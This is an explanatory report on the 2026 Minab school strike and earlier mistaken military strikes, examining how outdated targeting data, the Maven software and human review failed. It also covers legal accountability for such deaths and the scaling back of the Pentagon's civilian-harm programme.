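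The prosecutor gave the most detailed count, which *Pentagon Plans To Withhold Report on Minab School Massacre Past Midterms* (DeCamp, 2026) reproduces: 73 boys, 47 girls, 26 teachers, seven parents, a teacher's unborn child, a school bus driver and a technician from a nearby clinic. Banafsheh Zand, an Iranian-American journalist, objected in Fox News' *Hegseth announces Pentagon probe into deadly strike on Iranian school* (2026) that every figure then available came from the Iranian government. But Human Rights Watch (2026) matched some names on the lists of the dead with ages and other details on body bags and caskets. These matches support the reports that many children died, but they do not establish the total.

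Satellite images also show that the school had been separate from the base for about a decade. In 2013 the two were part of one compound. Cohen and colleagues report that by 2016 a fence divided them and the school had its own entrance. An image from 2018 showed brightly painted walls, a football pitch and play markings, and one from December 2025 showed dozens of people in the courtyard, apparently playing. The school also had a website, and online maps labelled it as a school.

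The school's opening date is less certain. The Washington Post (2026) also reports that the school may still have been affiliated with the IRGC's navy, and Zand said it taught the children of naval personnel. Neither would make the building a military objective, because teaching these children does not contribute to military action.

### How the old record stayed in use

The explanation for the error comes from people who spoke to journalists anonymously. Two of CNN's sources said US Central Command created the coordinates from outdated information supplied by the Defense Intelligence Agency. According to Newser, people familiar with the operation told the Washington Post that the building was listed as a factory, and that planners may have confused it with a nearby arms depot. Other sources say it was listed as a naval or IRGC facility. The sources disagree about the label, but they agree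 that staff chose the building deliberately, based on wrong information, rather than hitting it with a missile that missed the base.

*U.S. analyst's missed remark surfaced in inquiry into deadly Iran school strike* (2026), a Bloomberg investigation published in the Los Angeles Times, reports that an analyst had apparently noticed the change and recorded it in 2019, in an intelligence tool with no link to the official targeting database. Other staff looked at the building several times over the following years, but nobody corrected the database. The New York Times reported that targeting officials were using seven-year-old images. The 2015 US rules required a warning once images were more than 90 days old.

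The official database dates from the 1980s and often relies on people to type in changes. Its replacement is years behind schedule. When relations with North Korea deteriorated in 2017, US analysts needed more than a year to update their records on the most important targets there.

CNN reported in July that the targeting platform's built-in alerts flagged old information for renewed verification, but commanders set them aside to move quickly, according to three sources cited in Aydogan (2026), *US officers ignored intelligence alerts before fatal school strike in Iran*. Analysts had updated mobile and more threatening targets first, so fixed sites like the one in Minab remained largely unverified. "It was obviously old info," one source said. Two sources said this decision contributed directly to the attack on the school, according to Straight Arrow News' *US commanders ignored warnings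 before approving strike that hit Iranian school*.

Updating mobile targets first made some sense, but the use of a fixed building can also change. In Minab, the target's description would have become false even though its coordinates remained accurate.

The Los Angeles Times reports that Central Command vetted targets in the run-up to the war, although the findings have raised questions about whether commanders followed the vetting procedures. The latest US doctrine makes vetting an "optional process", in which officials review new images and disagreements about what a target is. A former senior intelligence official called it "unthinkable" to skip this step before the first day of a campaign. Vetting could have caught the error only if officials looked beyond the old database entry.

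*Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) reports that specialists in civilian harm did not review the site either. Central Command had cut their team from ten people to one, and planners did not involve it in the operation. Such a review was not compulsory, though it had become routine in recent years. *The U.S. Built a Blueprint to Avoid Civilian War Casualties* (Allam, 2026) reports that current and former officials believed the wider programme would almost certainly have reduced civilian harm if the administration had kept it. That claim covers many strikes, and the officials who described the Minab investigation did not know whether the team would have questioned this target.

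A recent image would have been the most direct check, since the playground was visible from above. If each comparison took ten minutes, an analyst could check 1,000 targets against new images in about 167 hours, or 21 eight-hour shifts. Central Command could probably have found that time for fixed targets in the weeks before the war, if it already had the images.

The software could keep an outdated target off the approved list until a named analyst had looked at a new image. An alert that a commander can dismiss for a whole list of targets gives much weaker protection. Requiring the new image would cause delay, and commanders would need an exception for real emergencies, but they would have to justify the exception for each target.

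### The dispute over Maven

Central Command staff put the site into the Maven Smart System with its old classification, and it emerged as a recommended target for the first day, according to the Los Angeles Times. People involved in the investigation said that Maven cut the time needed to prepare target lists from hours to several minutes. They also said that some staff relied too heavily on its AI and expected it to flag old information or inconsistencies. They could not explain where this expectation came from.

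If that is accurate, the staff made the kind of omission error associated with automation bias, treating the absence of a warning as a sign that nothing was wrong. CNN's sources, by contrast, say commanders saw warnings and ignored them. The accounts may concern different people or different parts of the software. Better warnings would help staff who had received none but would do little for a commander who had decided not to wait.

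Palantir denies that its software was at fault. A spokesperson told the Los Angeles Times that the company "is not responsible for the underlying data nor identifying intelligence deficiencies". Two people familiar with its contracts agreed that the government is mainly responsible for data quality. After the strike, Palantir added a function that re-examines the intelligence behind a target and looks for reasons to disqualify it. A person familiar with the work said it had already caught some anomalies. The new function shows that such a check was technically possible by then, but not that Palantir had earlier promised one.

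The sources quoted in Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* blamed people rather than software. Military Times summarises their argument as being that people had supplied Maven with outdated information. According to heise online's *Alleged US attack on school in Iran*, a chatbot such as Claude apparently played no decisive part in choosing the target. Military Times also cites Pentagon figures from 2024 in which Maven correctly identified about 60 percent of objects, compared with 84 percent for human analysts. Those figures have little bearing on Minab, because the reported problem was a false database entry, which a program could have passed on even with perfect image recognition.

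On present evidence, the information was wrong before Maven processed it. Maven may still have contributed if its ranking made the site more prominent, if its speed left less time for checks, or if its polished display made an old record look current. Investigators could test each possibility with the software logs, including any record of who dismissed the warnings.

### What officials and Congress have said

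In March, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced a formal investigation led by a general from outside Central Command. The investigator submitted the report in April, according to the Los Angeles Times, and Central Command was still reviewing it in June. Anonymous officials say the report found flawed intelligence, outdated images and excessive reliance on AI. In mid-October, the Pentagon said it had no updates and the investigation was continuing.

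In September 2026, the United Nations' fact-finding mission on Iran concluded that the US had not taken all feasible steps to check what it was attacking, and that this lapse "went beyond negligence". It found reasonable grounds to regard the strike as a war crime. The Pentagon declined to comment. Unlike the leaks from the US investigation, the mission's conclusion is on the record, but it is a legal assessment and cannot replace the internal records of who approved the target.

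Members of Congress asked about Maven within two weeks of the strike. In a letter of 12 March, more than 120 House Democrats asked whether AI had identified the school as a target and whether a person had verified the target's accuracy. Forty-six Senate Democrats had sent a similar request days earlier. Lawmakers demanded the findings again in July (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*), and more than 70 Democrats wrote to Hegseth on 8 October.

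The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms* cites unnamed sources who said that Hegseth's advisers intended to withhold the report on the strike until after the 3 November elections at the earliest. The House committee's defence bill would require the Pentagon to send the committee the report within 30 days of completing it. This deadline is weak because the 30 days would not start while the Pentagon describes the investigation as unfinished.

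### The Chinese embassy in Belgrade

A wrong location can pass through many reviews even when no AI is involved. On the night of 7 May 1999, during NATO's air campaign against Yugoslavia, an American B-2 bomber dropped five satellite-guided bombs on the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, killing three Chinese journalists. The intended target was the headquarters of a Yugoslav arms agency about 300 metres away.

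George Tenet, then director of the CIA, explained the mistake to the House intelligence committee that July. The CIA had nominated the agency as a target and knew its street address, but not its exact location. An officer estimated the position by comparing house numbers on nearby streets, and arrived at the embassy instead. Soldiers use this technique to find an approximate location, but it is far too imprecise for choosing where to drop a bomb.

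The databases did not reveal the error because they still listed the embassy at its former address, although it had moved to the new building in 1996. Satellite images showed no flag or other marking that would have identified the new building as an embassy. Thomas Pickering, the American diplomat who presented the US account in Beijing, called the database review circular. Staff at higher headquarters had checked the coordinates against information from the original nomination, so the two agreed.

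One intelligence officer doubted that the building was the arms agency and telephoned colleagues beforehand, but the attack went ahead. American diplomats who had visited the embassy could have identified the building immediately, but the review process did not require anyone to ask them. Locating the address by a second method would also have exposed the error. This account comes from the American investigation, and China rejected the explanation that the bombing was an accident.

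### The hospital in Kunduz

The no-strike list was correct when an American AC-130, an aircraft with heavy guns, attacked a hospital run by Médecins Sans Frontières (MSF) in Kunduz, Afghanistan, on 3 October 2015. MSF counted 42 dead. American and Afghan forces had meant to attack a government building a few hundred metres away, which the Taliban had reportedly seized. MSF had given the hospital's coordinates to the US military days before the attack.

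US Central Command's investigation of the 2015 Kunduz hospital strike, published in April 2016, found that the crew had taken off early for an emergency, without a full briefing or the no-strike list in the aircraft's system. Some of the aircraft's communications then failed, so it could not send video to headquarters. After a missile threat forced the crew to fly farther from the city, the targeting system pointed the sensors at an empty field instead of the intended building. The crew looked for a large building nearby that matched the description given by forces on the ground, and chose the hospital.

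When the aircraft moved closer, the system pointed correctly at the intended target, but the crew preferred the verbal description and kept targeting the hospital. They had seen the system fail shortly before, so algorithm aversion may explain this attack better than excessive trust in software. The American ground commander who requested the strike could see neither building.

Headquarters had one more chance to catch the error about a minute before firing, when the crew reported the coordinates of the building they were about to attack. Staff at Bagram air base had access to the no-strike list but did not realise that the coordinates belonged to the hospital. Software could have compared the coordinates with the list in well under a second. That check would have worked because the list was accurate, but it would have found nothing in Belgrade, where the list was wrong.

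### The drone strike in Kabul

On 29 August 2021, an American drone strike in Kabul killed Zemari Ahmadi, who worked for a US aid organisation, and nine members of his family, seven of them children. Three days earlier, a suicide bomber had killed 13 American service members and about 170 Afghans at the city's airport. The strike team expected another attack and had intelligence about a white Toyota Corolla, the same kind of car Ahmadi drove.

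The team followed his car for about eight hours and interpreted his stops and the containers he loaded as preparations for a bombing, although the containers probably held water. The Pentagon at first defended the strike, saying it had prevented an attack, then admitted the mistake less than three weeks later.

The Air Force's inspector general, Lieutenant General Sami Said, reviewed the strike and presented his findings that November. He found no violation of the law of war. He attributed the deaths to errors in carrying out the strike, along with confirmation bias and poor communication. Confirmation bias is the tendency to read new evidence as support for what one already believes. The video showed a child near the target about two minutes before the launch, though Said considered this easy to miss in real time.

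The team was watching Ahmadi live, so stale images did not cause the error. More hours of video did not help, since each ordinary stop seemed to add to the case against him. Additional observers who shared the team's suspicion would have followed the first reviewers' judgment. Said recommended assigning someone to challenge the team's interpretation. That person might have asked how an aid worker's day would look from above and how it would differ from the day the team had just watched.

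### The Fort Drum artillery accident

In March 2002 two artillery shells went astray during training at Fort Drum, a US Army base in New York State, killing two soldiers and injuring 13. The Army's findings became public mainly through press reports. According to those reports, nobody entered an altitude into the software that calculated how to aim the guns, so the program used zero, or sea level, although Fort Drum is well above it.

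Altitude matters because a shell follows a curve. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a target lies 200 metres above sea level but the computer places it at sea level. The computer then aims at a point 200 metres below the target, so the shell hits the ground early. Over level ground, a shell descending at 45 degrees would land about 200 metres short, and one descending at 20 degrees would land about 550 metres short. If the computer made the same error with the gun's altitude instead, the shell would fly too far.

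The program did the arithmetic correctly but used a false altitude, its default of zero. Zero was an especially poor default because it is also a real altitude, so a soldier who saw it on the screen could not tell whether someone had measured it or had forgotten to enter one. The accident probably would not have happened if the software had refused to calculate until someone entered an altitude, or if a second soldier had worked out the aim separately from a map.

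### The Patriot shootdowns

During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American Patriot air-defence batteries shot down two friendly aircraft. In March, one destroyed a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait and killed both crew members. On 2 April another shot down a US Navy F/A-18 over Iraq and killed the pilot. Investigators found that the Patriot system had classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar, and the F/A-18 as a ballistic missile.

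The British Ministry of Defence's inquiry into the Tornado, published in 2004, found that the classification rules for anti-radiation missiles were very general and that the Tornado's descent fitted them. The aircraft should also have identified itself as friendly by answering a coded radio query, but its equipment had probably failed. The battery lacked some of the codes for such queries. Much of its communications equipment had not arrived, so its crew could not see the wider air picture, which might have shown a returning aircraft.

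The crew believed a missile was coming towards them and had about a minute to decide whether to fire. They had trained to react to general threats rather than to recognise false alarms. The inquiry thought that if they had waited, the system would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its course changed. But waiting would have been dangerous if the object had been a missile, so crews needed another source of information, not just advice to be more sceptical.

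The Defense Science Board, a panel that advises the Pentagon, reviewed Patriot's performance in 2005. It criticised the friend-or-foe identification, the lack of shared information and a largely automatic operating approach. It also noted that about 60 Patriot units and 41,000 coalition flights had created millions of occasions on which a battery could observe a friendly aircraft. With so many classifications, even a system that is very rarely wrong can kill friendly crews repeatedly. If the chance of a fatal misclassification were one in a million, three million occasions would produce three on average.

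### The cases compared

The table's entries for Minab rely largely on anonymous accounts. The last column is a judgement, made in hindsight, about what would probably have worked.

| Case | Where the error entered | Why review missed it | Check that would probably have caught it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minab, 2026 | A database entry that nobody updated when the site became a school | Staff reportedly relied on the entry, and commanders set aside warnings about old data | A recent image, examined before approval |
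| Belgrade, 1999 | A rough method of finding a street address | Reviewers checked the nomination against itself, and databases had the embassy's old address | A second way of finding the address, or a question to diplomats |
| Kunduz, 2015 | The crew's visual match between a description and the wrong building | Headquarters did not connect the coordinates with the no-strike list | An automatic comparison with the list |
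| Kabul, 2021 | The team's interpretation of live video | Observers shared the same suspicion | A person assigned to argue that the driver was a civilian |
| Fort Drum, 2002 | A missing altitude, which the software replaced with zero | Zero looked like an ordinary value | A program that refused to calculate, or a separate calculation |
| Patriot, 2003 | Automatic classification of friendly aircraft as missiles | In the Tornado case, the crew had about a minute and no wider air picture | Working friend-or-foe identification and data from other radars |

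In Minab, an outdated database entry reportedly led to a school being targeted. In Belgrade, a bad method led planners to the wrong building, and an outdated address for the embassy removed a chance to notice the mistake. In Kunduz and Kabul, people misidentified what they were looking at, an error that did not depend on a faulty database entry. Of the six cases, only Fort Drum began with a software default.

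The Patriot cases are the clearest examples of people deferring to a machine. Such deference is only alleged in the Minab strike, and in Kunduz the crew would have done better to trust the machine. A rule that only told officers to doubt their software could therefore have made the Kunduz attack more likely.

In each case, a fact that could have prevented the deaths existed outside the immediate decision, on a commercial satellite image, in a diplomat's memory or on a no-strike list. This is a reason to prefer consulting a separate source over having another person read the same file. But hindsight makes this conclusion look stronger than it is, because investigators know after an accident which fact to look for, while a reviewer beforehand has to find it among thousands that do not matter.

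The six cases cannot show how common each kind of error is, because they are not a random sample. Embassies, schools and international hospitals attract attention from journalists and governments, and the deaths of friendly troops lead to formal inquiries. A mistaken strike on a remote farmhouse may get neither attention nor an inquiry. The selection also deliberately includes two cases in which the machine's output was at issue. Most importantly, there is no matching list of wrong nominations that a reviewer rejected in time, because nobody outside the headquarters has a reason to ask about a target that was never struck.

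## Who answers for a death that followed from a wrong calculation?

Investigators may find where an error entered a calculation and still not know who must answer for it, because the person who made the error may have broken no rule and the person who approved the strike may have had no way to see it. Each kind of accountability also has its own test, so the same strike can breach international law and end an officer's career without being a crime.

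In a hypothetical case using the warehouse from the casualty formula, a colonel approves a strike on a rocket workshop. Six months earlier, an image-recognition model labelled the building next door a warehouse, and an analyst accepted the label. The estimate is therefore 3 casualties, below the threshold of 10, so the colonel may decide alone. But displaced families live in the building, and the strike kills or injures 24 people. If the building type had been correct, the decision would have gone to a higher level.

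| Form of accountability | Who answers | What someone has to show |
|---|---|---|
| State responsibility | The state | Its forces breached international law, usually without any need to prove a guilty mind |
| Individual criminal liability | A person | A forbidden act, plus intent or knowledge (recklessness or negligence for some offences) |
| Command responsibility | A superior | Subordinates committed a crime that the superior knew or should have known about and failed to prevent or punish |
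| Military discipline | A member of the armed forces | A failure of duty, which can be mere carelessness |
| Compensation | The government | Its forces caused the harm; voluntary payments need no proof of fault |
| Civil claim against a developer | A company | A defect or negligence caused the harm, and a court is willing to hear the case |
| Oversight | A department and its leaders | No breach of law, but enough votes or a mandate to inspect |

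### What the colonel knew

The Rome Statute, the treaty that established the International Criminal Court, makes it a war crime to intentionally launch an attack knowing it will cause clearly excessive harm to civilians. The colonel meant to hit the workshop and expected 3 casualties. A mistake of fact excludes liability if it means the person lacked the required knowledge, so honestly relying on the estimate would normally be a defence. Under the statute, the mistake does not have to be reasonable, although judges will be less likely to believe a defendant who claims an unreasonable one.

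In September 2009 Georg Klein, a German colonel, ordered American aircraft to bomb two fuel tankers that the Taliban had stolen near Kunduz, Afghanistan. A single informant had repeatedly assured Klein's staff by telephone that only insurgents were there. The bombs killed dozens of people, many of them civilians. German federal prosecutors closed the case in 2010 because Klein had been convinced that no civilians were present. The legal reasoning would be much the same if he had relied on a casualty estimate instead of an informant.

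Now suppose that the invented colonel knew the tool was unreliable. His staff had told him that patrols visited ten buildings the model had labelled as warehouses and found families in four of them. If an occupied building means 24 casualties and an empty one means 3, he should have expected

(0.6 × 3) + (0.4 × 24) = 11.4 casualties

He could no longer honestly say that he expected 3, and 11.4 is above his threshold. His failure to ask for a new image would be hard to excuse, but it might still not be enough for a conviction at the International Criminal Court. Its judges have generally required the accused to be aware that a result will follow in the ordinary course of events, and a 40 percent chance falls short of that.

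Other courts set a lower standard. The UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia held that a "wilful" attack on civilians can include a reckless one. The United States has not joined the International Criminal Court and tries its service members under its own military code, which punishes some negligent killings and negligent dereliction of duty. For the war crime of a disproportionate attack, prosecutors would also have to show that 24 casualties were excessive. They might be unable to show this if the workshop supplied the rockets falling on a city, even if the colonel had known about every family.

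His knowledge also has to be fairly specific. A general notice that "the model may make errors" proves little, because every tool makes errors. A message saying that a drone operator had just seen children on the warehouse roof would come close to proving knowledge.

Command responsibility is a separate doctrine that covers a superior's failure to control subordinates who commit crimes, whereas the colonel answers for his own order. In the original case, the analyst made a mistake rather than committing a crime, and software cannot commit one, so the general above them would not be responsible under this doctrine. That would change if the analyst had knowingly replaced "housing" with "warehouse" to get the estimate below 10, the resulting attack had been a war crime, and the general had known about the practice and tolerated it.

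### Where the state may still be responsible

The Hague Convention of 1907, which binds the United States, makes a state responsible for all acts by members of its armed forces. A state that violates the convention's rules is liable to pay compensation if the case demands it. Attackers break the rule on precautions if they fail to do everything feasible to verify the target and limit the harm, even if nobody had a guilty mind.

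Suppose a relief agency had emailed a military liaison office a month earlier to report that families were living in the warehouse, but nobody had entered this in the database. The colonel, the analyst and the liaison officer might each have a reasonable excuse, even though the armed force as a whole had the information it needed.

Lawyers can disagree about whether this is a breach. The US holds that commanders must be judged in law on the information reasonably available to them at the time. On a narrow reading, if the colonel's mistake was reasonable, the state has done nothing wrong either. A broader reading covers everyone who planned the attack and what the force could feasibly have checked. The UN fact-finding mission concluded that the US had not taken all feasible steps in the case of the Minab school, which fits the broader reading better.

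The broader reading has an advantage for automated targeting because, under a narrower one, a state could reduce its legal exposure by scattering what it knows among offices and programs. But a force holds millions of records and cannot feasibly connect them all. The relief agency's email would count for more if the military had invited such reports in order to protect the people they described.

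Even a clear breach may never reach a judge. The United States has not accepted the general jurisdiction of the International Court of Justice since the 1980s, and individual victims cannot bring cases there. Without a court, settlement depends on diplomacy. After the United States bombed its embassy in Belgrade, China obtained $28 million for the building and $4.5 million for the dead and injured. Families bombed in a warehouse do not have comparable bargaining power.

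### Who faced discipline, and who received money

Disciplinary action requires the least proof, but commanders have wide discretion over whether to take it. After the 2015 attack on the Kunduz hospital, US Central Command announced administrative measures against 16 people, including a general. The measures ranged from counselling and retraining to reprimands and removal from command. Investigators found that some of those involved had broken the rules of engagement and the law of armed conflict. But Central Command said the attack was not a war crime because it was unintentional, and nobody faced a criminal trial. Médecins Sans Frontières, which ran the hospital, considered the penalties far too light and called for an independent investigation.

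Nobody was punished for the 2021 Kabul drone strike. The Air Force inspector general left discipline to the commanders, two senior generals recommended none, and Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin accepted their advice that December. Several people had made errors, but investigators did not find that any of them had broken the law of war.

In 2000 the CIA dismissed one officer and reprimanded six others for their part in choosing and checking the target of the Belgrade bombing. The bomber's crew, who had hit the point they were given, were not blamed.

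After the Kunduz strike, the US reportedly paid about $6,000 for each person killed and $3,000 for each person injured, and approved $5.7 million to rebuild the hospital. After the Kabul strike, the Pentagon offered the family condolence payments and help with leaving Afghanistan but did not publish an amount. Such payments are "ex gratia", meaning that the government makes them to express sympathy without admitting fault.

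In the warehouse case, the families could receive money even if the colonel had done nothing wrong, but they have no right to it, because the main US law on claims by foreign civilians excludes harm from combat. A 2019 law authorised up to $3 million a year for voluntary payments, enough for 500 deaths at the Kunduz rate. The Pentagon reported making no such payments in 2020, so a shortage of money was not the obstacle.

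### Suing the government or the developer

The families could also sue, but US courts have usually turned such cases away. After the USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988, relatives of the dead sued both the government and companies that had helped build the ship's combat system. In *Koohi v. United States* (1992), a federal appeals court rejected both claims. It held that the exemption for combat activities protected the government, and that the manufacturers owed no duty of care to people the military directed its weapons at.

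A developer could also invoke the Supreme Court's decision in *Boyle v. United Technologies* (1988), which protects a military supplier if the government approved reasonably precise specifications, the product met them, and the supplier warned the government of any dangers known to the supplier but not to the government. This defence might fit a commercial image model less well than a helicopter part, because the government may never have specified how the model should tell a warehouse from housing. The disclosure condition is still useful because it gives suppliers a reason to report known errors.

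Claimants may struggle even to establish who attacked them. The Daily Beast's *Pentagon Pete's Goons Make Admission About His Big Crusade* describes a lawsuit against the US government by more than a dozen Ecuadorian fishermen who survived a drone strike on their boat in March 2026. The Pentagon denies involvement, and a Washington Post report suggested that the CIA carried out attacks on Ecuadorian boats. The warehouse families would have to identify the attacking force and then show that a particular program had supplied the wrong label, and they would need records that only the military or its supplier holds.

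### The responsibility gap and the opposite worry

The philosopher Andreas Matthias named the "responsibility gap" in 2004. He argued that people can fairly be held responsible for a machine when they can predict and control its behaviour. A system that learns from data behaves in ways that neither its maker nor its user can fully predict. If it causes harm, blaming either of them seems unjust, and blaming the machine is pointless. In 2007 the philosopher Robert Sparrow applied this argument to autonomous weapons. He added that a war can be fought justly only if someone can be held responsible for the deaths, and concluded that using such weapons would be unethical.

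Khyati Singh extends this concern to decision-support software in *Human-in-the-Loop or Loophole?* (Small Wars Journal, 2026). In her example, software labels a hospital as a command centre. The commander has little time, the analyst cannot see the data behind the label, and the programmer wrote the code years earlier without knowing where it would be used. Singh calls the result an "accountability void".

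Others reply that commanders and states already answer for such deaths. Michael Schmitt, a scholar of the law of war, has long argued that the person who decides to use an autonomous weapon remains accountable for that decision. Khachatryan, in *Military AI Challenges Human Accountability*, points out that an algorithm has no legal personality and cannot form an intention, so responsibility has to stay with commanders, engineers and political authorities. The Pentagon has taken the same position, at least about operators and the chain of command.

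The two sides partly mean different things by "answer". The colonel clearly answers for the warehouse if the word means explaining a decision and possibly losing a command over it. Often nobody answers if it means being guilty of a crime, but that was already true in Kabul, where the errors came from people watching a video. Learned models could make such cases more common by adding errors that no individual could reasonably have noticed.

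Matthias's premise is also weaker than it first seems for a tool like the warehouse model. Nobody could have predicted this particular error, but ten visits were enough to suggest a high error rate. An official who knows about such a rate and keeps the model in service has made an ordinary human choice and can answer for it.

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish has the opposite concern. She coined the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame when an automated system fails, much as the front of a car absorbs the force of a crash, despite having had little control over the system. Singh also shares this concern, and objects to placing the whole burden on a final operator who had neither the time nor the information to contest a confident recommendation. Her two complaints are compatible, because punishing the colonel for a database error would leave no one accountable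 for the error itself.

Dorsey and Bo (2025) argue in *AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems in the Joint Targeting Cycle* that cognitive bias, system error and speed can all distort accountability. They also think that Israel's reported use of these systems could limit or even exclude meaningful human involvement in legally important decisions. If so, the person whose signature is on an approval would have decided very little.

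The outcomes in Belgrade, Kunduz and Kabul give only limited support to Elish's worry that blame will fall on the last person in the chain. The CIA punished the people who had chosen and checked the Belgrade target, those punished for Kunduz included a general, and nobody was punished for Kabul. In these cases, the danger that no one would be blamed was at least as real. However, none of them depended on a learned model, and three famous cases are weak evidence of how armed forces treat junior staff after less visible mistakes.

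Khachatryan proposes spreading responsibility among the people involved at each stage. Legal, technical and operational authorities would all sign recurring reviews of each system, and its logs would contain a "responsibility matrix" linking each stage to people with the power to act. In the warehouse case, the owner of the database would vouch for the age of the entry, and the official who accredited the model would vouch for its error rate. The colonel would still answer for weighing the harm against the military advantage. If eight people sign the same file, each can blame the other seven, so each signature should cover a specific claim that someone could later prove false.

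### The records an investigator needs

An investigator who has only the colonel's signature can establish who approved the strike but not why it went wrong. Depending on what better records showed, quite different people could be at fault for the 24 casualties.

| Record | What it might reveal about the warehouse | Who would then have to explain |
|---|---|---|
| Model version | The model that produced the label was not the one that testers had approved | Whoever installed it |
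| Inputs and their dates | The image was six months old, and the relief agency's email never reached the database | The database owner and the liaison office |
| Output as displayed | The screen showed "3" with no date or error rate | The designers and the accrediting official |
| Time spent and files opened | The colonel never opened the image, or had 40 files to approve in an hour | The colonel, or the headquarters that set the pace |
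| Changes and overrides | Someone changed "housing" to "warehouse" after a first estimate of 24 | That person, possibly to a prosecutor |
| Earlier error reports | The result of the ten visits reached the colonel, or stopped at his staff | Whoever knew and did nothing |

The record of changes may matter most in a criminal case. An estimate of 3 that came from an old database entry suggests a mistake. If the estimate fell from 24 to 3 within ten minutes, just before approval, the investigator has to find out whether the analyst had received better information or wanted to avoid a call to a higher commander.

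The force needs to save a copy of what was on the screen, separately from the underlying data, and where possible keep the old version of the model. A colonel can only react to what the screen shows, and a warning three menus away is easier to miss than one beside the number. Rerunning the software later may not recreate the display, because the database will have changed, the supplier may have replaced the model, and a language model can word its answer differently each time.

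Khachatryan wants the records of inputs and decisions to be tamper-resistant. One common method gives each log entry a short code calculated from its contents and from the code of the entry before it. If someone later edits an entry, its code no longer matches, and neither do the codes after it. A person who controls the whole log could recalculate all the codes, so another office should hold a copy of them.

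Good records could expose intelligence sources if an enemy obtained them. Officers who know that an investigator may see every click may also open images without reading them. Even with good records, some decisions will remain unclear. Joseph Chapa, the former officer who testified at the Lantos Commission hearing in September, warned that it can be hard to reconstruct how a complex system reached a recommendation. In those cases, investigators could still use the log to see what the model recommended and how people responded, which is usually enough to judge the people.

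Outsiders can use such records only if they are allowed to see them. According to Military Times, Deborah Brown of Human Rights Watch said at the same hearing that information about military AI has often come from journalists and whistleblowers rather than from governments.

### The US civilian-harm programme

In the United States, a Pentagon programme was supposed to reduce such errors and learn from those that still happened. Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin ordered a plan in January 2022, after years of criticism over civilian deaths, and the Pentagon released the Civilian Harm Mitigation and Response Action Plan that August. It contained 11 objectives and 133 actions, to be completed by the end of September 2025. In December 2023 the Pentagon issued DoD Instruction 3000.17, which made the programme standing policy, with assigned duties and procedures.

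In the warehouse case, the programme would have provided several chances to catch or correct the error. Analysts of the "civilian environment" would have studied who lived around the workshop. A "red team", a group assigned to challenge the planners, could have asked how anyone knew the warehouse was empty. After the strike, an assessment cell at the regional command would have investigated, and a shared database would have preserved the findings for other commands.

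The DoD Inspector General (2026), the Pentagon's internal watchdog, reviewed the programme in a report dated 13 May. It found progress up to February 2025, including new staff, policies and training, but the Pentagon had not fully completed any of the 11 objectives by the deadline. The report's main text rates seven as mostly complete and four as partly complete in February 2025, while an appendix puts the split at six and five.

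Some of the problems began before the Trump administration took office. The steering committee met seven times in two years and did not decide which offices were responsible for which actions until December 2024, the month of its last meeting. Commands struggled to hire qualified people. The Joint Staff had also not given the assessment cells minimum standards, such as a list of questions that every investigation should answer. Such a list would be the natural place to require investigators to ask whether software had contributed to a strike.

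The plan also required the Joint Staff to standardise its terms for levels of certainty. According to the inspector general, the Joint Staff did so in its advisory doctrine but never set the level of confidence a commander needs for positive identification. The Joint Staff replied that the plan required only common terminology. A commander whose screen shows "80 percent" still has no official figure to compare it with.

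The Pentagon then began cutting back much of the programme. In February 2025 its acting policy chief and the Army Secretary separately proposed abolishing or sharply reducing the Civilian Protection Center of Excellence, the programme's hub for training and analysis. That May the Pentagon asked Congress to repeal the law that requires the centre. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had not announced a decision by April 2026, but the Army had already stopped paying for the shared database, and many specialists had left or moved to other jobs. The inspector general describes the database in one place as on track for first use in October 2025, and in another as still unusable when people tested it.

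The inspector general concluded that the Pentagon "may not comply" with its own civilian-harm policy, which federal law requires it to have. The inspector general recommended better shared guidance for the commands and a plan to ensure compliance. Both recommendations remained unresolved. Elbridge Colby, the under secretary for policy, saw no need for a compliance plan because the Pentagon had appointed the official the law requires and the centre still had full-time staff. The inspector general answered that the official must also oversee a working policy, and that the law gives the centre specific tasks. The database alone was meant to support three of the centre's nine purposes set by law.

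Some critics thought the report too mild. The centre's former chief of harm assessments called it a "whitewash" in The Intercept (2026). An analysis in Just Security argues that the Pentagon is violating both its policy and federal law, a stronger claim than the report's "may not comply". The analysis also mentions doubts about the watchdog's political independence after the sudden dismissal of the previous inspector general.

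The cuts to the Pentagon's civilian-protection programme went against military advice. According to ProPublica reporting described by Fadel and Bowman (2026) in *Pentagon explores partially restoring civilian protection program*, Hegseth's staff had asked senior commanders to choose between a 65 percent cut, a small central office and complete abolition, but all the commanders favoured keeping a robust programme. The number of specialists fell from more than 150 to about two dozen. As of late August, Hegseth had not signed a proposal to raise it to about 70. Rose and Allam (2026), in *Senior officers advised Hegseth to keep civilian-protection program. He axed it anyway*, report that the US military has killed hundreds of noncombatants since the cuts. The timing alone does not show how many of those deaths the specialists would have prevented.

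Losing investigators also affects what the military can find out afterwards. In the week of the inspector general's report, the US commander overseeing the war in Iran said his forces had no way to corroborate reports of strikes on hospitals and schools. The Intercept pointed out that the abandoned database could have helped corroborate them.

### What inspectors and Congress can do

An inspector general can demand documents and publish findings but cannot punish anyone or order a department to act. Its access is also incomplete. During the evaluation of the civilian-harm programme, which ran from October 2024 to September 2025, policy officials refused to let the inspectors observe a steering committee meeting or use the tool that tracked the plan's progress. On 11 May, the DoD Inspector General announced a separate evaluation of the targeting cycle at US Southern Command, which runs US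 operations in Latin America. The command paused its strikes on alleged drug boats in late June, partly to review its procedures, and resumed them in August with revised guidance on identifying vessels. It declined to tell The Daily Beast what had changed. The new guidance may well be better, but outsiders cannot tell what was wrong with the old version or whether anyone was held accountable for it.

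Congress has more power, but in 2026 it mostly used that power to ask questions. At a House hearing on 15 May, the senior Democrat Adam Smith told Army Secretary Dan Driscoll, "You are in violation of the law right now on civilian harm." According to Military Times' *Congress clashes with Pentagon over civilian harm reduction program* (2026), Driscoll replied that the Pentagon remained committed to reducing civilian harm and attributed some of the disruption to reorganisation. In July Senator Elizabeth Warren and nine other lawmakers repeated the accusation in a letter that The Intercept quotes.

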